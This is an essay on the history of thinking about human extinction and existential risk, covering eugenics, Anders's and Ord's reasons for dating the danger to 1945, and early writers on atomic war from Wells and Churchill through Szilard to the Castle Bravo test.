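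Harper's account of Darwin works best here, because the supposed danger was slow, science appeared to predict it, and people could act against it. Harper distinguishes the American eugenics movement, dominated by economic anxiety and racism, from a British one with grander ambitions. The physician Caleb Saleeby announced in 1909 that "eugenics is going to save the world". Wells also supported eugenics, most strongly in the last chapter of *Anticipations of the Reaction of Mechanical and Scientific Progress upon Human Life* (1901).

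After the First World War the claims became more alarming. In 1926 Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern genetics, asked in an essay whether eugenics could stop civilisations from decaying. Two years later the doctor Charles Bond speculated in a public lecture that higher fertility among the elite might decide "race survival". He said of the poor, "We ought to welcome the extinction of the degenerate race." Harper later counted eugenicists among the elites who spread what he calls the extinction panic of the 1920s.

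J. B. S. Haldane's *Daedalus* (1923) predicts ectogenesis, the growing of embryos outside the womb. Harper quotes a sentence saying that this saved civilisation from "the greater fertility of the less desirable members of the population", but doesn't mention that it comes from an imaginary essay, which a rather stupid undergraduate reads to his tutor 150 years in the future. Haldane also makes fun of eugenic officials elsewhere in the book. Harper's reading still holds, though, because in this imagined future only a small, superior minority become the parents of the next generation. *Daedalus and Icarus Revisited*, in The New Atlantis, likewise finds in the book both a real possibility of self-destruction and a turn to evolution "as a form of salvation".

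Haldane's friend Julian Huxley, a biologist and Thomas Huxley's grandson, put the case most directly. He wrote in 1934 that man, unlike other organisms, can become the "conscious trustee" of evolution rather than its passive subject. In a lecture two years later he warned that without eugenics "Humanity will gradually destroy itself." So nine years before Hiroshima, a leading scientist described a danger to humanity that humans were causing and could prevent, and many of his colleagues took it seriously. Kelvin's prediction that the Sun would die had a far better scientific basis, but it described something humans weren't causing and couldn't stop.

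Most of Harper's other examples are weaker evidence about extinction. Haldane's undergraduate and Fisher are concerned with the collapse of civilisation, which would be an existential catastrophe only if humanity could never recover. In these texts, "race" could mean the human species, a nation or the writer's own class. Bond wanted one "race" to die out so that another could survive. The danger was also imaginary. Eugenicists mistook the effects of poverty for bad inheritance, and scores on intelligence tests rose during the twentieth century in many of the countries where they had expected a decline.

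### The missing word in *X-Risk*

Harper objects that the word "eugenics" never appears in Moynihan's book, which he calls an "obviously intentional omission". He points to the phrases Moynihan uses instead, such as the "daring task of redirecting our own evolution" for Haldane's eugenics. Moynihan presents ectogenesis as an anticipation of the radical feminist Shulamith Firestone, without saying why Haldane wanted it. Near the end of the book, he recommends "bioenhancement" as humanity's path to the future. His timeline uses the same word for one of the ideas that Haldane and the scientist J. D. Bernal brought together around 1930.

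Moynihan doesn't appear to have published a reply. Harper can't know Moynihan's motives from a missing word, but the words he used instead make an accidental omission unlikely, at least in the pages on Haldane.

One answer came from a supporter of longtermism, the view that protecting the far future should be a central moral priority. *Noticing the skulls longtermism edition* accepts as "indisputable" that efforts to avoid existential risks have links to racist and eugenic precedents, and admits that neglecting those roots is worrying. But it objects that critics ignore what longtermists do and why. It also calls it "farcical" to equate eugenics with transhumanism, the movement to enhance humans through technology. A commenter adds that extinction would be very bad for non-white people too. That is true, but Harper never denied it. He calls the aim of preventing extinction laudable, and notes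 that Haldane opposed imperialism and that Huxley spoke out against the Nazi programme. He objects to a history that celebrates these men's concern for the species but leaves out what they proposed to do about it.

Leaving out eugenics affects the dating most in the decades between Darwin and the Second World War. Moynihan credits Haldane and Bernal with the first coherent synthesis of ideas about humanity's long-term potential and the risks to it. That synthesis seems to come from science and philosophy alone if eugenics is ignored, but Haldane was writing forty years after Galton's 1883 book, in a country where an organised movement already claimed to be protecting humanity's future. Eugenics may well have been the first such movement, and a historian who dates existential risk thought from when people first organised against a supposed threat would have to consider 1883 as a starting point.

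The eugenics charge has no bearing on the case for earlier dates. Buffon and Byron described the end of humanity before Galton was born, and Sidgwick's argument about celibacy doesn't depend on anyone's heredity. The charge also has no bearing on whether people today are right to worry, because the danger from a comet doesn't depend on whether the first person to propose deflecting it was a eugenicist.

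Not long after the bombing of Hiroshima, Huxley spoke about nuclear weapons to some 18,000 people at Madison Square Garden in New York. According to Harper, he was optimistic, and suggested dropping a few hundred atomic bombs on the polar regions to melt the ice and give the world a more pleasant climate.

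## The case for 1945: Anders and Ord

Huxley's plan for the polar ice treated the atomic bomb as a powerful tool. Günther Anders thought this view misunderstood the bomb, because people use a tool to achieve some purpose, while a nuclear war would destroy whatever its leaders hoped to gain from it and might leave nobody alive.

Anders, a German Jew who had studied under the philosophers Edmund Husserl and Martin Heidegger, fled the Nazis in 1933, spent fourteen years in the United States and settled in Vienna in 1950. His main argument about the bomb is in the last essay of *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956). The book came out in English only in 2025, as *The Obsolescence of the Human*, but an American magazine had long before printed part of the essay as *Reflections on the H Bomb*. Anders gave shorter versions of the argument in *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, which a Frankfurt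 newspaper first published in July 1957, and in theses he wrote for students in Berlin in 1959. A Mexican journal reprinted the theses in Spanish as *Tesis para la Era Atómica* in 2019.

### From mortal to killable

Anders divides history into three ages according to what people could truthfully say about death. In the first age, all humans are mortal. In the second, all humans are killable, and here he has in mind the Nazi extermination camps, where murder was the normal way to die. In the third, "humanity as a whole is killable". The theses date this age from 6 August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima. Since that day, Anders writes, people have been able at any moment to turn any place on Earth, or the Earth itself, into another Hiroshima.

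Anders points out that earlier disasters had always left a survivor, a Noah or a Lot, and that floods, plagues and conquerors had destroyed cities and empires but spared the species. He infers that before the bomb people had hardly any idea of a danger to all of humanity. The two exceptions he allows are a minority of Christians who still expected the end of the world and "a handful" of natural philosophers who played with the idea of a cosmic catastrophe, such as death by cold.

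"A handful" is too few, since physicists accepted for more than forty years that the Sun would fail within tens of millions of years, and Wells and Russell had large readerships. But the mistake does little harm to Anders's argument, because he is dating the power to kill humanity and not, as Torres does, the belief that humanity will die. His list of ages leaves out a step that the Victorians had already taken. Between "all humans are killable" and "humanity as a whole is killable" he could have put "humanity as a whole is mortal", which is roughly what Helmholtz told his audience in Königsberg in 1854.

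Anders also thinks the bomb changed the basic question of ethics. Moral philosophers used to ask how people should live together, taking it for granted that there would be people, but now they must ask whether there will be any. The only exceptions he names are a few desperate nihilists of the nineteenth century. Sidgwick, who was no nihilist, had raised the question in 1874, but only as an example.

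### Would the past be lost as well?

Most arguments about why extinction would be bad concern the people who would never be born, but Anders also considers the dead. He argues that if nobody remains to remember the past, it will be as though it had never happened, so our ancestors would die a second time. In the *Commandments*, he says extinction would make history an episode between "two nothingnesses", a past that nobody remembers and a future that never comes.

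He uses a story from the *Thousand and One Nights* to explain what people would lose. In it, some passengers are famous on board a ship that nobody on land has heard of. The people who remember us have always been mortal too, but humanity used to continue after each of them died. Now humanity itself can end, which would leave nobody to remember anyone.

Taken literally, the argument is wrong. If everyone died tomorrow, it would still be true that Xenophanes had looked at fossils. People have also forgotten nearly everyone who ever lived. Ord counts about a hundred billion people before us, and observes that we rarely think of the first people to reach Australia some 70,000 years ago. If being forgotten were the same as never having existed, most of humanity would have died its second death long before nuclear weapons existed.

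The argument is better as a claim about value. People plant trees, write books and die for causes partly because they expect others to benefit, and extinction would make many of these efforts pointless after the fact. The political theorist Hans Morgenthau reached a similar conclusion in 1961. He thought that people who no longer believe in an afterlife cope with death by sacrificing themselves for something or by leaving something behind, and that nuclear war would destroy both consolations (Bousquet, *Nuclear existentialism*, 2024). On this view, extinction harms even people who died content. Sidgwick's utilitarian argument excludes this harm because it counts only happiness, which the dead can no longer lose.

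The American journalist Jonathan Schell also used the phrase "the second death", as the title of the middle part of *The Fate of the Earth*. For Schell (1982), the first death is the death of the people alive at the time, and the second is the death of humanity, which cuts off all future generations. Schell is closer to Sidgwick's and Ord's concern for the future than to Anders's concern for the past, though Ord also considers the past when he writes that extinction would squander every advance our ancestors made.

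### The Promethean gap

Anders uses what he calls the Promethean gap to explain why people think so little about a danger he considers so great. The gap is the distance between what humans can make and what they can imagine, feel or answer for. He named it after Prometheus, the Titan who gave humans fire. People used to imagine more than they could make, but according to Anders, technology has reversed this. He calls his contemporaries "inverted utopians" because they can't imagine what they produce, whereas ordinary utopians can't produce what they imagine.

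In the *Commandments*, Anders illustrates the gap with rough numbers. A person can repent one murder and can perhaps imagine ten, but has no difficulty in killing a hundred thousand. The feelings that would stop someone from strangling a neighbour don't grow with the number of victims, and beyond some number they stop working. Psychologists call a stimulus too small to notice "subliminal", so Anders calls effects too large for any reaction "supraliminal".

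The division of labour makes this worse. Thousands of people would each take a small step toward a nuclear war, and each could work conscientiously without seeing the whole. Anders sums this up with the proverb "Dirt divided by a thousand is clean", which he attributes to Molussia, a country he invented.

Claude Eatherly, who flew a support plane for the attack on Hiroshima, was one of the people who took such a step. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Günther Anders, the Philosopher at the End of the World* (2026), his tasks that day differed little from those on any other flight, though the mission killed 70,000 people. He later tried several times to kill himself and ended up in an institution. Anders published his correspondence with him. Eatherly's suffering shows that the gap varies from person to person, and that some people do feel the weight of what they helped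 to do, if only afterwards.

According to Political Theology Network's *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders*, Anders himself could not write about the bombing for some time. He said that after it his imagination, his thinking and even his mouth and skin went "on strike".

Anders's remedy is for people to practise stretching their imagination, to have "the courage to be afraid", and to frighten their neighbours too. He wants them to fear for future generations as well, and he wants the fear to send them into the streets rather than into hiding.

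The Parisians who panicked over Lalande's comet in 1773 show that ordinary people can fear a global disaster, at least for a few weeks. Anders could answer that a threat from outside is easier to fear than one produced by one's own industry. His claim that people can't feel in proportion to large numbers seems right, but it isn't specific to 1945. An artillery officer in 1916 or a slave trader in 1750 could also do more harm than he could feel. This gap between what people can do and what they can feel helps to explain why the danger persists, but it doesn't help to date when the danger began.

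In *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, the historian Jason Dawsey (2026) raises a Marxist objection to Anders. He asks what becomes of the conflict between workers and capitalists if the trouble is a failing all humans share. Anders wrote that it would be "outright absurd" to distinguish a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one. Dawsey thinks Anders thereby blamed machines for what capitalism does with them and left it unclear who could resist. A critique of technology that ignores profit and competition may even hinder the struggle for a free society.

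The objection is strongest against the word "we". The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) points out that only some humans have the power to destroy the world, and most can do nothing about it. Anders saw this himself, and in a passage that the editors of the Spanish theses quote, he calls it absurd and dangerous to write as if most of humanity had wanted or built the bomb, because talk of "the suicide of humanity" gives the people responsible an excellent alibi. In an omnicide by nuclear war, a few people would kill everyone else. Capitalism is also hard to blame for the bomb, since the Soviet Union had built one by 1949. Dawsey's questions about who is responsible and who will act are still good ones, but the answers wouldn't change the date, because if humanity as a whole became killable in 1945, that included both workers and capitalists.

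### Is it the last age?

Anders calls the atomic age the "Last Age", which he means as a logical claim rather than a prediction. He defines the age by humanity's ability to kill itself. People can't unlearn how to do this, so only the end of humanity could end the age, which makes it the last one "even if it should last forever".

In the *Commandments* Anders defends the middle step by imagining that every country stops testing bombs, then stops making them, then destroys all it has. People would still know how to build more. They might try to burn the blueprints, but he thinks these are as indestructible as Plato's ideas. Since we can therefore never aim for a world without the bomb, we can only aim never to use it, "although there will be no day on which we couldn't use it".

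Others drew the same conclusion. Bousquet quotes the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who wrote in 1958 that the danger of humanity perishing by its own actions "will never vanish again". He also quotes the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1961 that man "knows too much" to lose his capacity for self-destruction. Anders held to the idea for the rest of his life. In 1986, a few weeks after the Chernobyl accident, he opened a speech with the words "Dear contemporaries of the end times!" (*Ten theses on Chernobyl*, 1986).

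But the conclusion doesn't follow from the fact that people can't unlearn the physics, because knowing how to build a bomb is different from having enough bombs to kill everyone. In a fully disarmed world there would be many days on which nobody could use a bomb, because a country would first have to produce the uranium or plutonium, build the weapons and find a way to deliver them. Other countries might notice and stop it. Killing everyone would require a very large arsenal, which took the two superpowers years to build even when they were trying as hard as they could.

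Humanity could also stop being vulnerable to this kind of extinction even if the knowledge survived. If people one day lived on several planets, as Tsiolkovsky hoped, a war on one would not kill everyone. Anders might reply that they would take their weapons with them, but humanity could then kill itself only by attacking several worlds at once, which would make that age very different from his.

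Even if the possibility does last forever, the end may never come, and Anders doesn't claim that it must. Whether it comes depends on how the risk changes. A risk that stays the same in every century will almost certainly catch up with humanity in the end, as Laplace's reasoning about comets implies. If the risk shrinks fast enough, however, humanity has a chance of surviving forever. Suppose the risk is 1 in 6 in the first century and halves in every century after that. The chance of surviving forever is then

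(1 − 1/6) × (1 − 1/12) × (1 − 1/24) × … ≈ 0.70

In such a world, Anders would be right that the danger never disappears, but after a thousand years hardly anyone would have reason to fear it. Ord would then consider the period he is concerned with to be over.

### Ord's Precipice

Ord sees history as a growth in human power with three great transitions, the agricultural, scientific and industrial revolutions. The first atomic explosion, on 16 July 1945, began a fourth that he considers at least as important. He argues that from then on humanity might be able to destroy itself, and that the threat from within "exceeded the threats from the natural world".

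To support this claim, Ord needs an estimate of each quantity. For natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, he uses the past record. Mammal species typically last about a million years, or 10,000 centuries, which suggests an extinction risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century. That is also Ord's best guess for humans. Our survival so far supports a low figure too. *Summary of The Precipice*, a post on the EA Forum, gives a simple version of his argument. If the natural risk had been 1 per cent per century, there would have been a 99.9999998 per cent chance of humans dying out at some point in the past 200,000 years.

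Nuclear weapons have no such record, and Ord's figures for human-made dangers are judgements. According to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), he puts the existential risks from nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each over the next hundred years. His estimates of total existential risk are much higher.

| Danger | Ord's estimate | Multiple of natural risk |
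|---|---|---|
| All natural causes, per century | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| Nuclear war, next hundred years | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Climate change, next hundred years | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| All causes, twentieth century | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| All causes, next hundred years | 1 in 6 | about 1,700 |

Most of the final figure comes from technologies that did not exist in 1945, above all artificial intelligence and engineered pandemics. If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century, humanity would have about a 48 per cent chance of lasting four centuries and a 16 per cent chance of lasting ten. Ord therefore expects the Precipice to end within a few centuries, because humanity will either reduce the risk or be destroyed by it. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he compares the period to walking along a narrow ledge, with a cliff on one side and a long drop on the other, to reach safer ground.

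For Ord, 1945 began a period of heightened danger that can end well. Anders thinks it began a condition of existence that can't end while there are people. They also disagree about why humanity is in trouble. Ord writes of a gap between power and wisdom, which sounds much like Anders's Promethean gap, but he thinks better institutions and more foresight can close it. Anders locates the gap in the human mind and warns that efforts to stretch the imagination will fail again and again. Neither claims that people first thought of extinction in 1945.

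### Could the bombs of 1945 have killed everyone?

The atomic bombs of 1945 could not have killed everyone. By mid-August, the United States had exploded one in New Mexico and two over Japan. Killing the 2.3 billion people then alive would have taken more than 30,000 new bombs, even if each had killed as many people as the one at Hiroshima. The real number would have been far higher because most people lived in villages, not crowded cities.

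Bousquet argues that extinction by nuclear war became conceivable in practice only after the hydrogen bomb had made single weapons a thousand times more powerful and after the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in the mid-1960s. According to Schell, there were some fifty thousand warheads by 1982, which together had 1.6 million times the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb.

Ord's view of small arsenals counts against his date of 1945. He writes that North Korea, with less than 1 per cent as many warheads as Russia or the United States, "currently poses little threat to humanity's longterm potential". The American arsenal of 1945 was much smaller than North Korea's is now, and the United States had no nuclear-armed enemy. By Ord's standard, that arsenal posed almost no existential risk.

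Ord could answer that the explosion made the later arsenals possible, so the risk over the following century rose in July 1945 even if the risk that summer was tiny. But if he counts dangers that are still to come, the date moves from 16 July back to before the bomb, because a person born in 1900 who knew the future would also have seen the arsenals of the 1960s ahead. If Ord counts only what could kill humanity at the time, the date moves forward to the 1950s or 1960s.

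One danger was specific to that day. Some of the bomb's designers had feared since 1942 that it might set fire to the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who worked on the bomb, later recalled that Robert Oppenheimer took the possibility seriously enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe calculated whether nitrogen nuclei could react with each other and start such a fire, and found it incredibly unlikely. Emil Konopinski then made more careful calculations at Los Alamos and got the same result.

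Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gives a more alarming version, in which Enrico Fermi, by one account, put the probability of a fire as high as 10 per cent, and the calculations that ruled it out came only after the test. Bethe took part, so his memory deserves more weight, but the two versions would be consistent if the physicists made rough calculations before the test and full ones afterwards. If Fermi meant the 10 per cent seriously, he thought the test carried as much risk as about a thousand centuries of natural disasters.

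If Ord measures risk by what people knew at the time, this gives him a reason to choose the exact day, but not to treat it as the beginning of a period. The danger of fire ended when the atmosphere didn't ignite, and the danger from nuclear war had hardly begun. In any case, Ord bases his date on the risk from nuclear weapons, not on the risk of fire.

Judging by the arsenals, the Trinity test, which Ord uses as his starting date, is better understood as a convenient marker. EA Forum's *Trinity* notes that a group of geologists including Zalasiewicz has proposed starting the Anthropocene, the age of human influence on the Earth, at the second of the explosion. Ord comments that they would be choosing the date mainly for convenience, whereas he has the risk in mind.

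The same facts cause more trouble for Anders, because he gives two accounts of what makes humanity killable. In the 1956 book, he points to the stockpile. He writes that the existing bombs are enough to kill everyone, that all the experts agree on this, and that making more is therefore as senseless as trying to make someone deader than dead. A year later, in the *Commandments*, he points to the know-how, which would be enough even if every bomb were gone. If killing humanity takes a stockpile, the age began some years after Hiroshima and disarmament could end it. If the know-how is enough, the age can't end, but then "killable" can't mean what Anders claims in the theses, that anyone could kill humanity at any moment.

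His other arguments also fit the 1950s better. Anders holds that the bomb can't be a means because its smallest effect would be greater than any human purpose. Yet in August 1945 the American government used two bombs as a means of ending a war, and could still pursue other aims afterwards. His example of the Promethean gap is the hydrogen bomb, which is also in the title of the English version of his essay. He wrote the essay soon after the Castle Bravo test covered a Japanese fishing boat in fallout, and he seems to have read the danger of that decade back into 1945.

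Anders admits that he exaggerates, explaining at the start of the essay that people play the bomb down so much that a plain description would leave them with a false picture. He can also reply that he was interested in the type of weapon, not the number of copies, since in an age of mass production one working bomb means there can be thousands. Bousquet similarly defends the philosophers of the time, arguing that they saw the first bombs as opening the way to self-destruction. That is a reasonable way to date an age, but it makes 6 August 1945 the day people could foresee having the power to destroy themselves, which they did not yet have.

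### Does a low figure for nuclear war move the date?

Ord's estimate for nuclear war is only ten times his estimate for all natural causes, and he doesn't claim much precision for either. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the numbers are meant to show "the right order of magnitude". If his estimate for nuclear war is too high by one order of magnitude, the risk from nuclear war is no greater than the natural risk, and human-made risk might have overtaken natural risk only with later technologies.

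Our long survival can't settle the matter either. It rules out a natural risk of 1 per cent per century, but at a risk of 1 in 1,000 per century, Ord's figure for nuclear war, humanity would still have had about a 14 per cent chance of surviving for 200,000 years. The comparison depends on the evidence from other species and on what scientists know about asteroids and volcanoes.

The figure of 1 in 1,000, however, is for the hundred years from 2020, and the start of the Precipice depends on the danger during the Cold War. For the twentieth century, Ord estimates a risk of 1 in 100, a hundred times the natural risk, and nuclear weapons must account for most of it. He thinks the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 alone had a 10 to 50 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war. The Americans didn't know that the Soviet forces in Cuba had more than ninety tactical nuclear weapons for use against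 an invasion, or that one submarine captain had ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. So the low figure for this century doesn't undermine dating the start of the Precipice to the mid-twentieth century, though this evidence suits 1962 better than 1945.

Ord's estimates also imply that even a full nuclear war would probably not have destroyed humanity's future. If the crisis had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing such a war, and the existential risk for the whole century was only 1 per cent, he can't have given the war more than about a 10 per cent chance of doing so. Anders, by contrast, claimed that the bombs of 1956 were certain to be enough. Scientists in the 1950s worried mainly about fallout. They did not identify nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would darken the sky for years and ruin harvests everywhere, until the 1980s.

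Schell wrote just before the work on nuclear winter, and admitted that nobody could be sure whether a nuclear war would kill everyone. But he argued that people must not gamble with the whole human future, however small the risk, because a small chance of an infinite loss is still an infinite loss. An asteroid also has a small chance of ending humanity, and Schell's reasoning would make that risk exactly as bad as the risk from nuclear war. Ord avoids this problem by comparing risks by their probability.

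Finding that no nuclear war could ever kill everyone would weaken Anders's case for 1945 more than Ord's. Ord also counts an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as an existential catastrophe, so a nuclear war could qualify even if millions survived. Anders's third age depends on the whole of humanity being killable, so a few families surviving on an island in the Southern Ocean would be enough to undermine it.

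## Fear of self-extinction before and after Hiroshima, 1914 to 1961

Writers on future wars in the first half of the twentieth century often used words such as "suicide" and "extermination" for disasters they expected some people to survive, so to find out whether the bomb of 1945 gave people a new fear, we have to look at what each writer thought would happen.

### Wells's atomic war

The fear that atomic physics might destroy the world is older than atomic weapons. In the early 1900s, Frederick Soddy and Ernest Rutherford discovered that radioactive atoms of one element turn into atoms of another. Some people then worried that this change might spread from atom to atom until the whole Earth had turned into helium, according to an extract from *Human Extinction* on the website Big Think (Torres, 2023).

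In *The World Set Free*, Wells (1914) used Soddy's science to imagine a weapon and coined the name "atomic bomb" for it. Airmen throw the bombs from their planes by hand. The bombs contain a fictional element, Carolinum, which makes them burn for weeks, months or years and give off radioactive vapour, rather than explode once. By the spring of 1959, about three years into the war, bombs are burning in nearly two hundred places. Most of the world's capitals are on fire, millions of people have died, and large areas have no government. Wells also foresaw that such weapons might spread. Before the war, a man can already carry enough energy in a handbag to wreck half a city, and adventurers and fanatics keep bombing after the governments want peace.

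The novel is nevertheless about the ruin of civilisation and its recovery. The surviving rulers meet in the mountains above Lake Maggiore and agree to form a world government, and the narrator tells the story from the happier age that follows. A soldier who sees the bombs fall fears they will "shatter every relationship and institution of mankind", but he doesn't expect everyone to die.

In a 1921 preface, Wells described the book differently, summing up its main thesis as a warning that separate sovereign states would bring disaster after disaster on mankind and "perhaps" would "destroy our race altogether". Nothing in the story goes that far. Wells had lived through the First World War since writing it, and he seems to have read his later fear back into the novel, much as Skinner warns historians not to do with other people's books.

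Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, suggest the novel is arguably the first discussion of the existential risk from atomic weapons. That is fair if existential risk includes a permanent collapse of civilisation, because for a time the damage in the story seems almost beyond repair. But it would be wrong to call it the first discussion of extinction by atomic weapons.

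### Churchill's "extermination"

Winston Churchill made a much stronger claim ten years later in his essay *Shall We All Commit Suicide?* (Churchill, September 1924). For most of history, he wrote, people had been too badly organised and too poorly armed to wipe each other out, since "One cannot do much with a clumsy club." The First World War had changed this. Modern states could direct whole populations, and scientists had given them new weapons, many of them meant for a campaign in 1919 that the armistice prevented. Humanity now had the tools with which "it can unfailingly accomplish its own extermination". Churchill added that mankind had never been in this position before, which is roughly what Anders would later claim about 1945.

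*Churchill Asks the Perennial Question* (Freeman, 2010) reports that League of Nations officials reprinted the essay as a pamphlet in the United States and distributed more than 250,000 copies within two weeks.

Later in the essay, Churchill says that such a war might ruin the world and cause "an immeasurable diminution of the human race" if the two sides are evenly matched. If one side has a large scientific advantage, it will enslave the other. People survive in both cases, and the weapons he lists fall well short of killing everyone. They include poison gas, blight to destroy crops, anthrax to kill cattle, plague to poison "whole districts", and pilotless aircraft. He also wonders whether a bomb the size of an orange could have the force of a thousand tons of explosive and "blast a township at a stroke". The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima was about fifteen times as powerful as that.

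So Churchill's essay is poor evidence that people in the 1920s expected extinction, but quite good evidence of concern about existential risk in the wider sense. He writes that death stands ready to pulverise what is left of civilisation "without hope of repair", which matches Ord's unrecoverable collapse. He also thinks people can prevent this and should make doing so their main aim, and he proposes strengthening the League of Nations. Freeman describes the essay as the first in a series Churchill wrote to support the League, so Churchill had a reason to make the alternative sound as bad as possible.

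### What Schiller and Haldane really predicted

When Harper describes the fears of the 1920s, he also quotes Haldane and the philosopher F. C. S. Schiller. Both wrote alarming sentences and then qualified them.

In *Tantalus*, Schiller (1924) reported that "our best prophets" feared we would use our growing knowledge to commit suicide. Harper ends the quotation there, but Schiller immediately replied that "there is nothing novel in the present situation". He argued that humanity has always known enough to wreck itself and has always known how to avoid doing so.

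Schiller thought that war might destroy the human race, and that "sheer destruction" might come before people had time to reform. But he considered war only a more dramatic route to extinction than biological decline, and most of the book is a case for eugenics. He comes closest to discussing particular weapons in a dream at the start, in which Tantalus grabs at the fruit of the Tree of Knowledge. One fruit explodes and covers him in blood-red juice, and another pours out a heavy yellow-green vapour, presumably to suggest high explosives and chlorine gas.

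Haldane (1925), in *Callinicus*, wrote that if people could use the forces inside the atom, only divine intervention could save humanity from "complete and peremptory annihilation". He clearly meant extinction, but he dismissed the possibility for the foreseeable future. Physicists could break into an atomic nucleus only by bombarding atoms with particles, of which perhaps one in a million hit. Haldane compared this to trying to open a safe by firing keys at it from a machine-gun a mile away. He expected the problem to remain unsolved even when people were taking holidays on the moon.

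The rest of Haldane's book is a defence of chemical warfare, and it undermines much of Churchill's essay. Mustard gas had caused 150,000 casualties in the British army, but fewer than 4,000 of them died. Haldane also calculated that chemists could make explosives at most about twice as destructive as the best they had, so Churchill's orange-sized bomb would have to be atomic. Of these writers, Haldane best understood what it would take to kill everyone, and he told his readers not to expect it soon.

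In the same series of short books, the physicist Fournier d'Albe (1925) used the word "suicide" differently. He wrote in *Quo Vadimus?*: "If the race dies, it will die by suicide." He meant that a people might lose the will to live or to have children, and he considered a voluntary death of the whole race the only kind of suicide "at all conceivable". He worried about new germs and new rays from space that might make everyone sterile, but he did not consider weapons or war as a cause of extinction, even though he was writing a year after Churchill's essay.

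Wells came closer to the later fear than any of them. In a passage from the early 1920s that Harper quotes, he predicted that new scientific wars, with the hunger and social breakdown they caused, would lead "at last either to complete extinction or to a degradation beyond our present understanding". The cause was human, and Wells thought people were already heading toward it. But he didn't explain how war and hunger would kill the last survivors, and he thought humanity might survive in a degraded state instead.

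### How Szilard opened the safe

The physicist Leo Szilard read *The World Set Free* in 1932. The next year he read a newspaper report in which Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" for much the same reason as Haldane. By Rutherford's figures, only one particle in ten million hit a nucleus. Rutherford's confidence annoyed Szilard, who went for a walk in London and thought of a way round the problem.

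Rutherford's particles had an electric charge, and the nucleus repelled them. Neutrons, which physicists had discovered only the year before, have no charge and can get in much more easily. If an atom released two neutrons whenever one neutron hit it, those two could split two more atoms, then four, then eight. After n steps, the number of atoms splitting would be

2ⁿ

At the eightieth step, about 1.2 × 10²⁴ atoms split, or roughly half a kilogram of uranium, and the whole process takes about a millionth of a second. Nobody had to improve the aim of Haldane's machine-gun, because once one atom had split, the neutrons it released could split others.

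In March 1939 Szilard and a colleague, Walter Zinn, tested whether uranium releases neutrons when it splits, which would show as flashes on a screen. At first they saw none and were relieved, until they noticed that the screen was unplugged. They switched it on, watched the flashes for a while and went home. Szilard recalled having very little doubt that night that the world was "headed for grief".

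### August 1945: a bigger hammer

*A Fireball in the Marshall Islands* (Torres, 2023) argues that almost nobody connected the atomic bomb with human extinction when they heard about Hiroshima. People saw it as a much more powerful weapon, with which states could devastate each other but not wipe out the species. Torres previously thought that people began to fear extinction as soon as they heard the news.

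Apocalyptic language at the time did not always mean that the writer expected human extinction. Newsreels repeated an eyewitness description of the bombing as "Doomsday itself", and a radio commentator said that for all anyone knew, "we have created a Frankenstein". In "The Bomb and Civilization", an article he began in the three days between the two bombings, Bertrand Russell wrote that "either we shall all perish" or people must acquire a little common sense. But when he described the worst that atomic war could do, he predicted that all large cities would disappear and the survivors would live in small farming communities, as in the Dark Ages.

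The slogan and the forecast differ in Russell's article in the same way as in Churchill's essay, so counting only one of the two as evidence of a fear of extinction would be inconsistent. An American lieutenant made a similar forecast in 1946. When a reporter from an Ohio newspaper asked him about the next major war, he said he didn't know, but that in the war after that "they'll be using spears".

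Soon after the Japanese surrender, Time magazine printed passages by the American critic Dwight Macdonald, one of the bomb's fiercest opponents. He condemned the scientists for using the bomb when nobody knew how deadly its "radioactive poisons" would be or how long they would last, but the danger he saw was a "decline to barbarism", not the end of humanity. He was especially disturbed that a society could organise huge numbers of people to make such a weapon without their knowing what they were making. Eleven years later, Anders made this point about the division of labour central to his philosophy. Part of Anders's moral argument was therefore already in print in 1945, without the claim about extinction.

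The same article in Time reports a Gallup poll in which 85 per cent of Americans approved of using the atomic bomb on Japanese cities, while 49 per cent opposed using poison gas. Most of those who opposed gas explained that they feared the enemy would use it in return, and the magazine found it strange that they did not apply this reasoning to the bomb. The poll suggests that many people thought of the bomb as something Americans did to others, which fits Torres's account. But it didn't cover extinction, and someone can approve of using a weapon once and still be terrified of it.

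Some of the scientists were more frightened than the public. In 1947 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by veterans of the bomb project, put a clock on its cover with the hands at seven minutes to midnight. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, its editor moved them to three minutes to midnight. In 1953, when both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs, the hands moved to two minutes, the closest they came to midnight that century. The scientists' alarm therefore peaked before the test that Torres considers decisive. However, midnight on the clock stood for a catastrophe that would not necessarily kill everyone.

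### Szilard and Einstein in 1950

The best counterexamples to Torres come from early 1950, just after President Truman decided to develop the hydrogen bomb. In February Szilard explained in a radio discussion how such bombs could be made to kill everyone on Earth. They would be surrounded with a material that absorbs neutrons and turns into long-lived radioactive dust, which the winds would carry round the world. The idea became known as the cobalt bomb, after the metal that would work best. That month Albert Einstein said on American television that if the hydrogen bomb succeeded, it would be technically possible to poison the atmosphere and end all life on Earth.

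Torres writes that commentators first explicitly worried about nuclear weapons killing everyone in 1954, and in Salon that Einstein and other physicists began to alert the public in 1955. Szilard and Einstein had voiced this worry four or five years before those dates. The weaker claim that almost nobody thought this way before 1954 may still be right, because the views of two famous physicists don't show what the public thought.

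Somebody would have to build Szilard's cobalt bomb on purpose, and no government had a good reason to build a weapon that would also kill its own citizens. Listeners could treat it as a warning about madmen. After 1954, they had to consider that an ordinary nuclear war might do the same thing by accident.

### What Castle Bravo changed

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Physicists had predicted an explosion equal to about six million tons of TNT, but it reached about fifteen million, roughly a thousand times the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

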